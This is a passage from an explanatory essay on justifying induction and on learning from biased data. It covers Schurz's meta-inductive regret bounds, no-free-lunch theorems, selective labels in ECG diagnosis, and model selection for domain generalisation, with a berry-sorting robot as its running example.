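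The problem can be worse when the methods are people or programs that react to the learner. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) describes deceivers who predict well until the learner copies them and then predict badly. They can drive the learner's success rate down to zero.

A cleverer way of choosing a leader wouldn't solve this, because Putnam's steps can make any learner that must answer 0 or 1 wrong every time. The guarantee therefore depends on the learner being able to answer with a number between 0 and 1, but the robot must either serve a berry or not.

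One remedy is to choose at random, serving the berry with probability 0.7 if the weighted average is 0.7. The bound then applies to the expected number of mistakes, as long as the outcome does not depend on the random choice. Schurz thinks an answer to Hume cannot rely on this condition, because it assumes something about the world. He proposes using a group of learners instead. With ten robots and an average of 0.7, seven would serve the berry and three would throw it away. The guarantee covers the group's average success, though rounding adds a loss of at most 1/(2k) per round for k robots. This may be enough for someone who owns all the robots, but it does not protect a person who relies on only one of them.

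### Schurz's answer to Hume

Schurz calls generalising about events "object-induction" and generalising about the success of methods "meta-induction". His argument combines a theorem about meta-induction with an observation about object-induction.

The regret bound is a theorem that, in every possible world, a meta-inductive learner does about as well as the best method whose predictions and record it can access. If one of those methods were a clairvoyant, the learner would end up following her. This repairs Reichenbach's argument, and it avoids rule-circularity because mathematics supports the weighting rule regardless of its past success.

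Schurz argues that because object-induction has so far done better than its rivals, we are justified in continuing to favour it. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, notes that Schurz spends less than two pages of a 372-page book on this part of the argument. In those pages, Schurz claims that in many fields some inductive method has been significantly more successful than every non-inductive one, and that the reverse has not happened in any field.

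Schurz claims that meta-induction is optimal, which is a weaker claim than that it is reliable. He says it cannot succeed without competent methods in the pool, and that even the best method available may be a poor one. If all ten of a robot's methods misjudge 40% of berries, the theorem is compatible with the robot misjudging 40% too. He therefore recommends applying meta-induction to whatever methods we have while we keep looking for better ones.

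We also need to know that science has beaten its rivals by a wide margin, and Sterkenburg suspects that this may be too much to claim. The leading method may have more weight than any single rival but less than all of them together, and Sterkenburg points out that the learner's prediction can then be far from the leader's. In the example with 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, if nine methods are level and the leader has lost 10 units less than each of them, the leader has only 30% of the weight. With a lead of 50 units, it has 99%.

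### Pools that are infinite or still growing

Arnold (2010), in *Can the Best-Alternative Justification Solve Hume's Problem?*, objects that meta-induction provably fails against an infinite number of rival predictors. The problem can be seen even with a very large finite pool. Suppose the pool contains one method for every possible list of T yes-or-no answers, which makes 2^T methods. Whatever happens, one of them will predict every answer correctly. The regret bound becomes 0.59 × T. This is worthless, because a learner that always predicts ½ loses only 0.5 × T.

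Schurz replies that people can consider only finitely many methods, and the same is true of any machine. But people keep inventing new ones. In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, a follow-up with the same main title, Sterkenburg (2019) argues that the justification needs a kind of optimality that holds as the pool of methods expands. Schurz cites a theorem for this case too, which allows the pool to grow without limit as long as the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially with time.

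No real list of methods is likely to exceed this allowance. It is harder to decide how to score a method that is added late. A method invented in round 900 made no predictions in the first 899 rounds. We can work out what it would have predicted, but its inventor may have designed it to fit those outcomes. Schurz accepts "predictions" of past events only if nobody used knowledge of those events to design the method. That rule seems right, but a machine can follow it only if it knows how each method was designed.

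### How far ahead the justification reaches

The weights change after every round, so the method with the most weight today may have little next month. Sterkenburg concludes that even if the argument succeeds, it justifies following science only "for now". He still thinks this would be an important result, since people have to decide now whether to trust science or a horoscope.

Schurz separates two complaints here. If "for now" means that new evidence could overturn the justification, he sees no problem, because the same is true of every scientific theory. But if it means that the learner has no justified prediction beyond the next round, he agrees that this is a real gap and tries to fill it.

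Schurz proposes having the methods predict events many rounds ahead, then repeating the exercise with the events in different orders. The pool must include a basic inductive method, such as the straight rule, and methods that always give a high probability to one particular outcome. He argues that if the learner's combined predictions are approximately exchangeable, we may treat the pattern as general.

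The constant methods detect change. Suppose an event now happens 10% of the time but will happen 90% of the time starting fifty rounds from now. A learner that keeps separate weights for short-range and long-range predictions could give the event a low probability in the near term and a high one later. But it can learn the long-range weights only from long-range predictions whose outcomes are already known. If no such change has happened before, the learner can't use those weights to predict the first one.

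Past events can greatly extend the range over which we can test a method. Scientists have worked out ancient temperatures from oxygen isotopes in Greenland ice, so we can test a method on ice ages, which occur roughly every 100,000 years. Schurz accepts that the justification covers only "predictively assessable" spans, those for which we can check predictions. He thinks we need a further kind of argument to claim that a law holds forever, one that infers the law because it best explains the pattern.

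Some critics deny that the argument justifies object-induction even for the next round. They say it shows only that object-induction and the meta-inductive learner are about to make nearly the same prediction. Similarly, if a stopped clock and a working clock both show noon, only the working clock gives us a reason to believe it is noon.

I find this objection to Schurz's conclusion convincing, but a designer can get round it. If the theorem supports the weighted average, the robot can use it without establishing whether object-induction deserves any credit.

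### Which method has won?

Before we can credit object-induction with the best record, we have to say which predictions came from it. Bakshi calls this the identification problem. Induction has predicted sunrises and the mass of the electron well but gives little useful guidance on stock prices, and it would be cheating to count a method as inductive only where it worked.

Schurz and his colleague Paul Thorn have suggested that Norton's local background facts could pick out the inductive methods in each field. Bakshi thinks the two theories conflict. For example, Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride has the same crystalline form as barium chloride. On Norton's theory, this was a good inference from the start because a known fact about crystals supported it. A learner that goes by track records would have had no reason to favour it, since it had not yet outperformed anything.

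Sterkenburg avoids the problem by treating science as a single method that competes with horoscopes and demagogues, without defining it further. The problem hardly arises for a machine, because its pool is a list of programs and it can score each one without deciding which count as inductive.

Bakshi's other objection, the indetermination problem, does affect machines. For any method with a good record, there are others, similar to Goodman's "grue", that have made exactly the same predictions so far but will make different ones later. These methods have the same record, so they get the same weight.

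Suppose a pool of ten contains the colour rule and nine copies of it that will reverse their predictions tomorrow. After 1,000 successful rounds, all ten have equal weight. Tomorrow the learner will give a red berry a 10% chance of being edible. If the colour rule stays right, the learner must observe 17 more outcomes before it gives the true answer a probability above ½. The learner's regret stays within the bound throughout.

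Schurz would keep such copies out of the pool because they need longer programs than the original. Bakshi answers that excluding them gives them a weight of zero, and so assumes that the world will not behave as they predict, even though the argument was supposed to need no assumption about the world.

Bakshi is right about that, although the theorem still holds for any finite pool of methods. But the designer can't avoid an inductive bias by following whichever method has predicted best, because choosing which methods to include is already a choice of bias.

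### One free lunch among many

The regret bound is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems. The weighted learner's loss, averaged over all possible sequences of 0s and 1s, is ½ per round, the same as that of every method in its pool. Wolpert explains that the theorems compare two methods' average losses, whereas the regret bound compares their losses on each sequence. He regards Schurz's result as one of many "free lunches" that sequence-by-sequence comparisons allow.

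The pool of "always 0" and "always 1" shows how both results can hold. Over 1,000 rounds, the learner's loss never exceeds that of "always 1" by more than about 19 units. But when every outcome is 0, the learner loses fewer than 10 units and "always 1" loses 1,000. The learner does slightly worse than "always 1" on many sequences and much better on fewer, and their average losses over all sequences are exactly equal.

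Wolpert doubts that this is a reason to prefer the learner. In standard Bayesian decision theory, only expected loss matters, so a better worst case is no extra advantage. He adds that the guarantee is weak when applied to scientists' practice, because they compare only a few theories and seldom switch after a single observation.

Schurz replies in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023) that Wolpert's averages amount to a uniform prior over sequences. There are uncountably many infinite sequences on which meta-induction does better in the long run than the methods it dominates, but that prior gives them a total probability of zero. His answer to anti-cross-validation, which picks the method with the worst record, is that if it ever started to win, a learner with access to its predictions could add it to the pool and follow it.

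Schurz and Wolpert can agree on all the mathematics here. A designer who has probabilities for the possible sequences should use them, and the weighted learner may then not be the best choice. If the designer has no such probabilities, they can still reasonably want a machine that never falls far behind a method it could have used. The bound guarantees this as long as the outcomes keep arriving.

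### When the outcomes stop

Some learners see only part of the feedback. If the robot throws a berry away, for instance, nobody finds out whether it was edible. Schurz notes that the theory covers such problems, which computer scientists call multi-armed bandits. The learner must sometimes ignore the track records so that it keeps gathering information about every option, and its regret bound is slightly worse. It also still has to see the results of the actions it takes.

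Suppose the robot returns to the first valley for 1,000 rounds, with ten methods in its pool and somebody to report every outcome. As before, the colour rule and the slope rule never make a mistake there. Suppose also that each of the other eight methods is wrong about half the time. The learner's total loss is then less than 13, well within the limit of 34. This tighter bound holds because the methods' combined weight starts at 10 and cannot fall below 2. By the end, the colour and slope rules each have half the weight, and the other eight have practically none.

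The robot then moves to the second valley and finds a red berry on the north slope. The colour rule predicts 1, the slope rule predicts 0, and the learner predicts ½. Suppose the colour rule is correct there. If the learner kept seeing outcomes, the slope rule's weight would fall with every berry on which the rules disagreed, and the learner would lose fewer than 6 more units however long it stayed.

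If no outcomes arrive, step 4 never happens and the weights stay as they are. The learner therefore predicts ½ for every disputed berry. It loses 500 units on every 1,000 such berries, while the colour rule loses nothing. The bound does not cover these rounds, because it requires an outcome after each one.

Leaving the colour rule out of the pool would make things worse, because the slope rule would then have nearly all the weight and the robot would confidently reject every edible red berry on the north slope. Even if outcomes did arrive, the bound would guarantee only that the robot did about as well as the best of its nine methods, and perhaps none of them is any good in the second valley.

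Equal weights also depend on luck. Suppose the robot's camera misjudged the colour of twenty berries in poor light in the first valley, so that the colour rule lost 20 units and the slope rule lost none. The slope rule would then have 94% of the weight. In the second valley, the robot would give every red berry on the north slope a 6% chance of being edible, because of twenty misjudged berries in the first valley, where no red berries grow on the north slope.

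## Experience that is systematically misleading

Twenty berries seen in poor light led the robot to favour the other rule over the colour rule. No number of further berries from the first valley would have corrected this, because the two rules agree on all of them.

More data do cure ordinary bad luck. If a method misjudges 10% of berries, a random test of 100 berries might easily show 6 mistakes or 14, but a random test of 10,000 will usually show a rate between 9.4% and 10.6%. The test still measures only the source that the berries came from. We can split the total gap in two:

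error in use − error on the data = (error in use − error at the source) + (error at the source − error on the data).

The second bracket shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of data points. The first bracket, here called the slant, stays the same size however much data there is. Experience is misleading when the slant is large, because error on the data then does not estimate error on the cases where the learner will be used, and more data of the same kind does not help. For a learner choosing between two methods, the worst slant is one that makes the worse method look better, as happened when the pickers threw away bad red berries before the robot saw them.

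### Two worlds that look the same

A short proof shows how little a learner can guarantee about cases outside its experience. Two worlds, A and B, give the learner the same experience but have opposite outcomes in each of n cases whose outcomes it never sees, where every outcome is either 0 or 1.

1. The learner has the same data in both worlds, so its method makes the same n predictions.
2. Each prediction is right in exactly one of the two worlds.
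3. If the method makes k mistakes in world A, it makes n − k in world B.
4. These two numbers add up to n, so at least one of them is n/2 or more.

Every method therefore errs on at least half of the unseen cases in one of the worlds. For a method that tosses coins, the same is true on average. With ten possible answers instead of two, we can build ten such worlds, and every method errs on at least 90% of the unseen cases in one of them.

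This argument uses the pairing behind Wolpert's theorem, but it needs only two worlds that the learner cannot rule out. It does not average over all targets, so objections to how such an average is weighted do not apply. It holds even if the learner has unlimited data and, like the theorem, it covers rules for choosing among methods.

Knowledge helps by ruling out possible worlds. If the learner knows enough that any two that remain must agree on 90% of the unseen cases, the argument implies unavoidable mistakes on only 5% of those cases.

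*Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme version of Colored MNIST, the digit pictures whose colours reverse between training and testing. Every 0 in training has a red background and every 1 has a blue one, so a learner cannot tell from the pictures whether the task is to distinguish digits or colours.

Ye and colleagues also say what a learner with data from several sources would have to assume to escape this difficulty. A feature is informative if it separates the labels in every source, and its variation is the largest difference between sources in how it is distributed among cases with the same label. The learner would have to assume that an informative feature that varies little across the training sources also varies little across all the others. From this assumption they derive a limit on how much worse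 a classifier can do in a new source. The assumption is false in the digit example, because the training sources are all alike, so background colour does not vary across them, but it reverses afterwards.

### Do most large samples resemble their population?

Donald Williams and David Stove thought the mathematics of sampling gives a more hopeful answer. If half the berries in a population of one million are edible, then in about 97% of all possible samples of 3,000, the share of edible berries is within two percentage points of the true share. That percentage is even higher if the true share is not one half, and the size of the population hardly affects it.

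Campbell and Franklin (2004), in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*, argue that a learner should be confident that its sample matches the population. If we know only that 99 of the 100 balls in a barrel are red, we should be 99% confident of drawing a red one. In the same way, the learner holds one of an enormous number of possible samples, nearly all of which match the population.

Critics objected that this follows only if the learner's sample was drawn at random. Marcus Giaquinto imagined that many non-black ravens live in remote places where people seldom see them. Most possible large samples of ravens would still be representative, but the samples people actually collect would not.

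Campbell and Franklin reply that the learner only needs to have no reason to think its sample biased; it need not know that the sample is random. If a dog fetches a ball from the barrel, we may expect a red one, unless we have reason to suspect that somebody trained the dog to avoid red. They add that a defender of random sampling must infer that a random sample probably matches because most random samples do. Anyone who accepts that inference, they say, should also accept that a large sample probably matches because most large samples do.

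The two arguments do have the same form, but the learner usually knows more about its sample than how large it is. Suppose the two valleys contain equally many berries. Of all possible samples of 3,000 berries from both, fewer than one in 10^900 come entirely from the first valley, and the robot's sample is one of those. The sample is certainly not typical in location, which matters if location affects edibility. Campbell and Franklin think the learner should assume that it does not unless there is a positive reason to think otherwise. But they also accept that farmers should randomise their trials, because soil often differs from one side of a field to the other. By their own standard, a designer who sends the robot to another valley has a reason to doubt that location is irrelevant.

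Under their rule, a learner can also be justified in being more confident because it knows less. A robot that doesn't know the pickers taste the berries has no reason to think its sample is misleading, so under the rule it is justified in being almost certain of something false. The rule may correctly describe what it is reasonable to believe, but a designer who wants correct predictions still has to ask how the berries reached the robot.

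Even when the sample is random, the argument can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Maher, like Hacking, rejects the final step, from "most samples match their population" to "this sample probably matches". Suppose 999 barrels in 1,000 hold exactly half red balls and one holds 53%. We pick a barrel at random, draw 3,000 balls fairly, and find that 53% are red. By Bayes' rule, the chance that we have the unusual barrel is only 18%, so this sample probably does not match its barrel to within two percentage points.

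### Samples that somebody chose

People often collect whatever cases are easiest to reach. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* mailed about ten million mock ballots, mostly to people listed in telephone directories and car registrations. More than two million replied, and the magazine forecast that Alf Landon would win the presidency with about 57% of the vote, but Franklin Roosevelt won with about 61%. A random sample of that size would almost certainly have come within a fifth of a percentage point of the actual result. The bias came from who was on the lists and who chose to reply, so another two million ballots from the same lists would have had the same bias.

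### Outcomes seen only for accepted cases

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing and credit. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that people trying to improve a decision system must evaluate the new system on data collected under the old one.

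Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, show that this can reverse a useful signal. They study acute coronary syndrome, in which the blood supply to the heart suddenly falls. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, reveals some forms of the syndrome but can look normal in others. Only an invasive test can establish whether a patient has it, and doctors give that test to few patients.

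Doctors test a patient with a harmless-looking ECG only if something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test result. Among tested patients, a harmless-looking ECG can therefore be a sign of hidden disease. A learner that sees only ECGs and test results will pick up this pattern, although it does not hold for untested patients.

The testing rule from the simulation shows how strong the effect can be. A warning sign outside the ECG appears in 90% of patients with the hidden form and 10% of the rest. Doctors test 90% of patients with the sign. Among patients without it, they test 5% of those whose ECG looks harmless and 90% of those whose ECG looks alarming. Suppose also that 20% of patients have the hidden form, whatever their ECG looks like. Of the patients without the hidden form, 5% have visible disease if the ECG looks harmless and 35% if it looks alarming.

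Of 1,000 patients with harmless-looking ECGs, about 200 have the hidden form, and doctors test 163 of them. They also test 108 of the other 800, and about 5 of those 108 have the visible form. So about 168 of the 271 tested patients, or 62%, are ill. The same arithmetic gives the other entries.

| ECG | Share ill among all patients | Among tested patients | Among untested patients |
|---|---|---|---|
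| Looks harmless | 24% | 62% | 10% |
| Looks alarming | 48% | 48% | 48% |

A learner with perfect knowledge of the tested patients would rank harmless-looking ECGs as more dangerous, which is the wrong order for the untested patients. In the simulation, the ranking of untested patients became worse than chance once hidden cases made up about 35 to 40% of all illness.

Schubert and colleagues then trained three ECG models on hospital patients who had undergone the invasive test. The models predicted which of these patients would receive a stent or bypass surgery. Each model's score was the probability that it ranked a patient with the outcome above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 on tested patients. On about 66,000 emergency visits without testing, they scored only 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting a major cardiac event within 30 days.

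Part of that fall may reflect the change of outcome. Nobody knows which untested patients needed a stent, so cardiac events were used instead, and these have other causes too. This is less of a concern in a second experiment, which tested every model on the same events in the same untested patients. A model trained to recognise blocked arteries, which often show on an ECG, scored 0.709, while one trained on unstable angina, which often does not, scored 0.310. Of the tenth of patients the angina model rated safest, 34.3% had events, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it rated most at risk.

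The explanation fits one result less well. The researchers had listed NSTEMI, another kind of heart attack, among the forms that may be hard to see on an ECG, yet the model trained on it scored 0.680. So their mechanism explains the reversal for angina well, but it is harder to predict which conditions will show a reversal.

### Avoiding what went badly

A learner can bias its own experience. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. They offer it as an alternative to the usual explanation that people and organisations avoid risk because of their character or culture.

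Suppose an option succeeds 60% of the time, and a learner abandons it forever if its first two tries both fail. This happens to 16% of learners (0.4 × 0.4), who will always believe that the option never works. The 36% whose first two tries both succeed may at first think that the option always works, but they keep using it and find out that it does not. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that learners of this kind correct their overestimates but not their underestimates.

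If the other learners keep going, their estimates approach 60%. The average estimate over all learners approaches 0.84 × 60% + 0.16 × 0% = 50.4%, almost ten percentage points too low. If the alternative succeeds 55% of the time, about one learner in six will permanently use the worse option and never see evidence of the mistake.

The bias comes from when the learners stop, not from the individual tries. Suppose 1,000 learners each plan 100 tries, but the 160 whose first two tries fail stop there. The average of the learners' estimates is then about 51%, but pooling all 84,320 tries gives an expected 50,592 successes, which is exactly the true rate of 60%. A designer with many robots should therefore pool their raw records rather than average their estimates. A single robot that has stopped can correct its estimate only by trying the option again.

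Denrell extends the theory to learners that keep trying an option they think is inferior, but less often. These learners therefore correct their pessimism more slowly than their optimism. The berry robot is an extreme case. If it follows the slope rule and throws away every north-slope berry untasted, it will never see an outcome that counts against the rule.

### Survivors, teachers and change

Bertrand Russell described a chicken whose owner fed it every day until he wrung its neck. The chicken could learn only from the days it survived, and its owner fed it on all of them.

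If 1,000 chickens each face a 1% risk of death every day, about 366 will be alive after 100 days. Records collected only from the survivors will show no deaths, whether the daily risk is 1% or zero. Someone who also knows that there were 1,000 chickens at the start can estimate the risk from the number missing. An individual chicken could treat its survival as some evidence against a steady daily risk, but not against a plan to kill it on day 101, because it would survive the first 100 days under that plan too.

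Medical data can have a similar problem. If doctors withdraw life support from a patient because they expect no recovery, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of predicting neurological recovery, uses ordinary measures of accuracy for patients whose outcome is certain, and for the others relies on experts' guesses about what would have happened.

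Examples can also come from somebody with a purpose. Campbell and Franklin discuss a case by Bipin Indurkhya in which a person in a sealed room passes balls out through a slot, one at a time, and takes each one back. After 3,000 balls, 95% have been black. The room holds a million balls, but the person may have used only one black ball and one white one. Further balls would only measure the person's habits more exactly. Campbell and Franklin agree that the suspicious circumstances should make us reluctant to generalise here. They also describe an innocent version, in which somebody filled the room with bags of white balls and then bags of black ones, so that black balls lie nearest the slot. A well-meaning teacher could mislead the robot in much the same way by showing it only the clearest examples.

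The world can also change after the learner has collected its data. The standard example is a moth of the English Midlands that became darker as factories covered the trees with soot. Even a large random sample of pale moths from before the factories would have been a poor guide to later moths. Campbell and Franklin mention that some researchers had questioned this history, but they accept that animals' colours sometimes change over time. Unlike the other sources of slant, change over time cannot be prevented by collecting data more carefully.

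### Reweighting the data

If a designer knows how the data differ from the cases of use, giving some cases more weight than others may correct the slant. Suppose that 90% of the robot's tested berries come from south slopes, that half of the berries in use will, and that a rule misjudges 5% of south-slope berries and 40% of north-slope ones. Its error on the data is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%. The correct weight for each kind of berry is

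weight = share of the cases of use / share of the data.

That gives 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for south slopes and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for north slopes. The weighted error is 22.5%, which is the error rate the rule will have in use.

The method assumes that, within each kind, the cases with known outcomes are typical of the rest, and that every kind that occurs in use also occurs in the data. The second assumption is called overlap. If red berries from north slopes occur in use but not in the data, their weight is a positive number divided by zero, and there are no cases to apply it to. The two-worlds proof then applies in full to those berries.

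Weak overlap is nearly as bad. If only one of 1,000 sampled berries comes from a north slope, but half of the berries met in use will, that one berry gets a weight of 500 and accounts for half of the result. By a standard measure of effective sample size, the 1,000 berries are equivalent to about four equally weighted ones. Statisticians therefore often require strict overlap, which keeps the chance of seeing each kind's outcome above some fixed positive level.

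The heart patients show what happens when the other assumption fails. Both kinds of ECG occur among the tested patients, so a designer can reweight them to match how common they are in the whole population. But 62% of the tested patients with harmless-looking ECGs are ill, and giving all of them the same larger or smaller weight doesn't change that percentage. In Schubert and colleagues' simulation, weights based on the ECG alone did not prevent the reversal, but weights based on each patient's true probability of being tested, which took into account information the model never saw, corrected the ranking. Outside a simulation, a designer seldom knows those probabilities.

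De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections often fail even when the learner sees everything the decision-makers saw. This can happen when there is a lack of overlap. If experts always reject a certain kind of case, nobody sees an outcome for it, even if the experts are open about their reasons. The paper proposes using the experts' consistency to fill in some of the missing information. This is sensible if the experts are right when they agree, but the data cannot confirm that they are.

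Another approach is to estimate the missing outcomes with a model fitted to the known ones. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) uses this approach, which it calls extrapolation, and notes that without further assumptions, selective labels do not determine a predictor's average loss. Extrapolation can work well if the pattern in the known cases also holds in the missing ones. But the estimated outcomes cannot be used to check whether it does, because they were calculated on the assumption that it does.

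A more cautious designer can report a range. Suppose we know the outcomes of 70% of cases and a method misjudges 10% of those. Its overall error is at least 7% if it is right about all the other cases, and at most 37% if it is wrong about all of them. More data of the same kind will make both bounds more precise, but the 30-point gap between them will remain. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains only partial answers when a decision-maker, such as a judge, may have information the algorithm lacks. To get a single figure, it assumes strict overlap. It also assumes that, given the recorded facts, whether an outcome is missing does not depend on what it would have been.

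Seeing the new cases without their outcomes is not always enough either. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reviews theorems about learners that have labelled data from one source and unlabelled data from another. If the two sets of inputs are too different, a learner can have an error above ½ more than half the time, even when each input has the same correct label in both sources and some available hypothesis does well on both. A learner may also fail when the inputs are similar, if no available hypothesis does well on both sources.

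### What a learner can detect from inside

The two-worlds argument also limits any program meant to detect slant. In one world the unseen cases follow the pattern in the data, and in the other they do not. The program receives the same data in both, so it either raises a false alarm in the first or misses the problem in the second. A learner cannot tell from its data alone that its experience is representative, but it can detect some kinds of slant that leave traces in the data.

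| Source of slant | What the learner's record may reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen sample | New cases look unlike the old ones | Whether the chooser knew the outcomes |
| Selective labels | Which cases have no outcome | What those outcomes would have been |
| Own avoidance | How seldom it tried an option | Whether the option is better than its record |
| Survival | How long it has survived | Dangers that leave no survivors |
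| Teacher or adversary | Repetition or inconsistency, if the teacher is careless | What the teacher held back |
| Change over time | Changes that have already affected outcomes | The first change of a new kind |

Avoidance is the easiest to notice, because a learner can keep a log of its own choices. If the learner gave up on an option after two tries, the log shows how weak the evidence about that option is.

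Differences in the inputs are also fairly easy to find. The robot can mix berries from both valleys and train a program to predict which valley each came from. If the program does much better than chance on berries held back from training, the berries in the two valleys differ visibly, and the robot can look for new kinds of berry. This test does not use edibility, so it works before anyone has tasted a berry in the second valley.

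The same test can flag a harmless difference, such as slightly larger leaves, and miss the most dangerous kind of change. If the second valley had the same colours on the same slopes in the same proportions, but red berries were poisonous there, the program could do no better than guess, even though every prediction of the colour rule would be wrong.

The pickers' bias is harder to detect. They send red berries from north slopes, so no kind of berry is missing, and each outcome they report is true. If the robot could also see the untouched bushes, it might notice that red north-slope berries are rarer in its deliveries than on the hillside, but pickers who dislike climbing would produce the same shortage. To tell the two explanations apart, the robot needs to know that the pickers tasted the berries first, which a list of colours, slopes and outcomes does not include.

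## Choosing a method by substitute tests

Nobody has tasted a red berry from a north slope in the second valley, so the robot's designer cannot check how well any rule sorts them. But the designer could try the rules on berries from a third valley, or on some other food. In a substitute test, people judge a method by trying it on cases they can check, although it is meant for cases they cannot. This helps only if methods that do well on the test also tend to do well in use. That is an assumption about the world, and it differs for each kind of substitute test.

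### Picking a model for an unseen domain

Researchers in image recognition call this problem domain generalisation. A learner trains on data for one task from several sources, called domains, and then has to work on a new domain. For example, it may learn to recognise objects in photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then have to recognise them in sketches.

Besides an algorithm, the designer has to choose settings, such as how fast to adjust the network's weights and how heavily to penalise features that differ between domains. Each combination of settings produces a different network, and the designer has to pick one without any labelled examples from the new domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that some earlier papers did not explain how this choice was made, so readers could not rule out that the researchers had used labels from the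 test domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe three ways of picking:

1. Hold back part of each training domain, pool these parts, and choose the network with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that cases in the new domain resemble those in the old ones.
2. For each combination of settings, train several times, leaving out a different domain each time and testing on it. Then retrain on all the domains with the settings that had the best average. This assumes that old and new domains all come from one distribution over domains, much as Baxter assumed for tasks.
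3. Test on labelled examples from the new domain. This "oracle" is useful for research, but a designer who had such examples would not need a substitute test.

The first two ways of testing can favour different methods. Suppose method A memorises where the good berries grow in each valley it has visited, and guesses in any other valley. Method B learns a colour rule that is right 90% of the time everywhere. On held-back berries from the visited valleys, A scores 100% and B scores 90%. When the designer leaves out a whole valley, A scores 50% there and B still scores 90%. The robot should therefore use A if it will stay in familiar valleys, but B if it will travel to new ones.

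Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the network, because it too needs an assumption about how new data relate to old. They therefore consider a domain generalisation algorithm incomplete unless whoever publishes it also specifies how to choose its settings. Under Wolpert's theorem, too, selection is a learning problem that needs such an assumption.

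### Specialised algorithms against plain training

They then compared nine algorithms on seven image collections. One was plain training, which minimises the total error on the training examples regardless of which domain each came from. The other eight were designed to handle new domains. For instance, one gives more weight to the domains with the largest errors, and several learn features that have similar distributions in every domain.

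The researchers hid one domain at a time, tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm, and repeated the whole study three times. This required training 45,900 networks. The table shows average accuracy on the hidden domains, in per cent.

| Way of picking | Plain training | Best specialised algorithm | Worst specialised algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back data from training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 | 65.5 |
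| Leaving out one domain at a time | 63.8 | 64.7 | 61.1 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.4 | 68.2 |

However the researchers picked the networks, no specialised algorithm beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average.

The second way of picking gives lower averages than the first, mostly because of Colored MNIST, a collection of digit pictures whose colours are linked to the labels differently in each domain. Without that collection, plain training averages 69.5% with the first way and 68.7% with the second, so the gap shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8.

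On Colored MNIST, the results also depended heavily on how networks were picked. Invariant risk minimisation, one of the specialised algorithms, looks for features for which the same final classifier works best in every training domain. With the oracle, it reached 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for plain training. With held-back data from the training domains, it reached 51.8%, compared with 52.0% for plain training. The search had produced networks that coped much better with the changed colours, but a designer using held-back data would not have picked them.

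Jiang and Teney (2024) report in *OOD-Chameleon* that six later studies agree with Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz that no single algorithm beats plain training across a range of datasets. One of the six is OoD-Bench, which compares sixteen algorithms on two kinds of shift. Jiang and Teney explain that each algorithm makes its own assumption about what stays the same and does well only where that assumption holds.

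### When accuracy on familiar data is a good guide

Accuracy on held-back data from the training domains is easy to measure, and there is some evidence that it often predicts accuracy elsewhere. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version of plain training beat the best published results on four image collections, scoring 67.5% against 65.5% on one set of household and office objects, for example. They credit a larger network, varied versions of the training pictures, careful tuning and, on one collection, more training data. These are standard ways to raise accuracy on familiar data, and they seem to have raised it on unfamiliar data too.

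A simple calculation shows how the relation can reverse. Suppose that a digit's shape indicates the right label 75% of the time in every domain, while its colour does so 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the new domain. A network goes by colour in a randomly chosen share s of cases and by shape in the rest. Its accuracy, in per cent, is then

- on familiar data: 75 + 10s
- on new data: 75 − 65s

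As a network relies more on colour, it loses 6.5 points of accuracy on new data for every point it gains on familiar data. Someone who picks the network with the highest accuracy on familiar data will pick s = 1, which scores 85% there and 10% on new data.

If the candidates all go by shape and differ only in how well they detect it, the two accuracies rise together. Familiar accuracy is therefore a good guide when the candidates differ mostly in general skill, but a bad one when they differ mostly in how far they rely on something that will change. The designer cannot tell which situation applies from the familiar accuracies alone.

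Jiang and Teney mention several heuristics for predicting a network's accuracy on new data, including some that rely on a straight-line relation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the new data. These heuristics require trained networks and unlabelled examples from the new domain, and they rest on assumptions that nobody can verify without labels.

Ye and colleagues, who defined the variation of a feature across sources, use it to improve the test. They pick the network with the highest value of

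accuracy on held-back data − r × average variation of its features,

where r sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that in the digit example there were two training domains, and that colour was right 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. Its variation is then 10 points, while shape has none. A network that goes by colour scores 85 − 10r and one that goes by shape scores 75, so the choice depends on whether r is greater than 1. The right value of r depends on how much more the features will vary in unseen domains. Since nobody knows this in advance, Ye and colleagues estimate r from the spread of accuracy and of variation among the better candidates.

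In tests on three image collections, with 200 networks for each hidden domain, this rule raised average accuracy on hidden domains by 1.66, 1.00 and 0.63 percentage points compared with picking by accuracy alone. It did better in nine of the twelve cases, made no difference in two and did worse in one.

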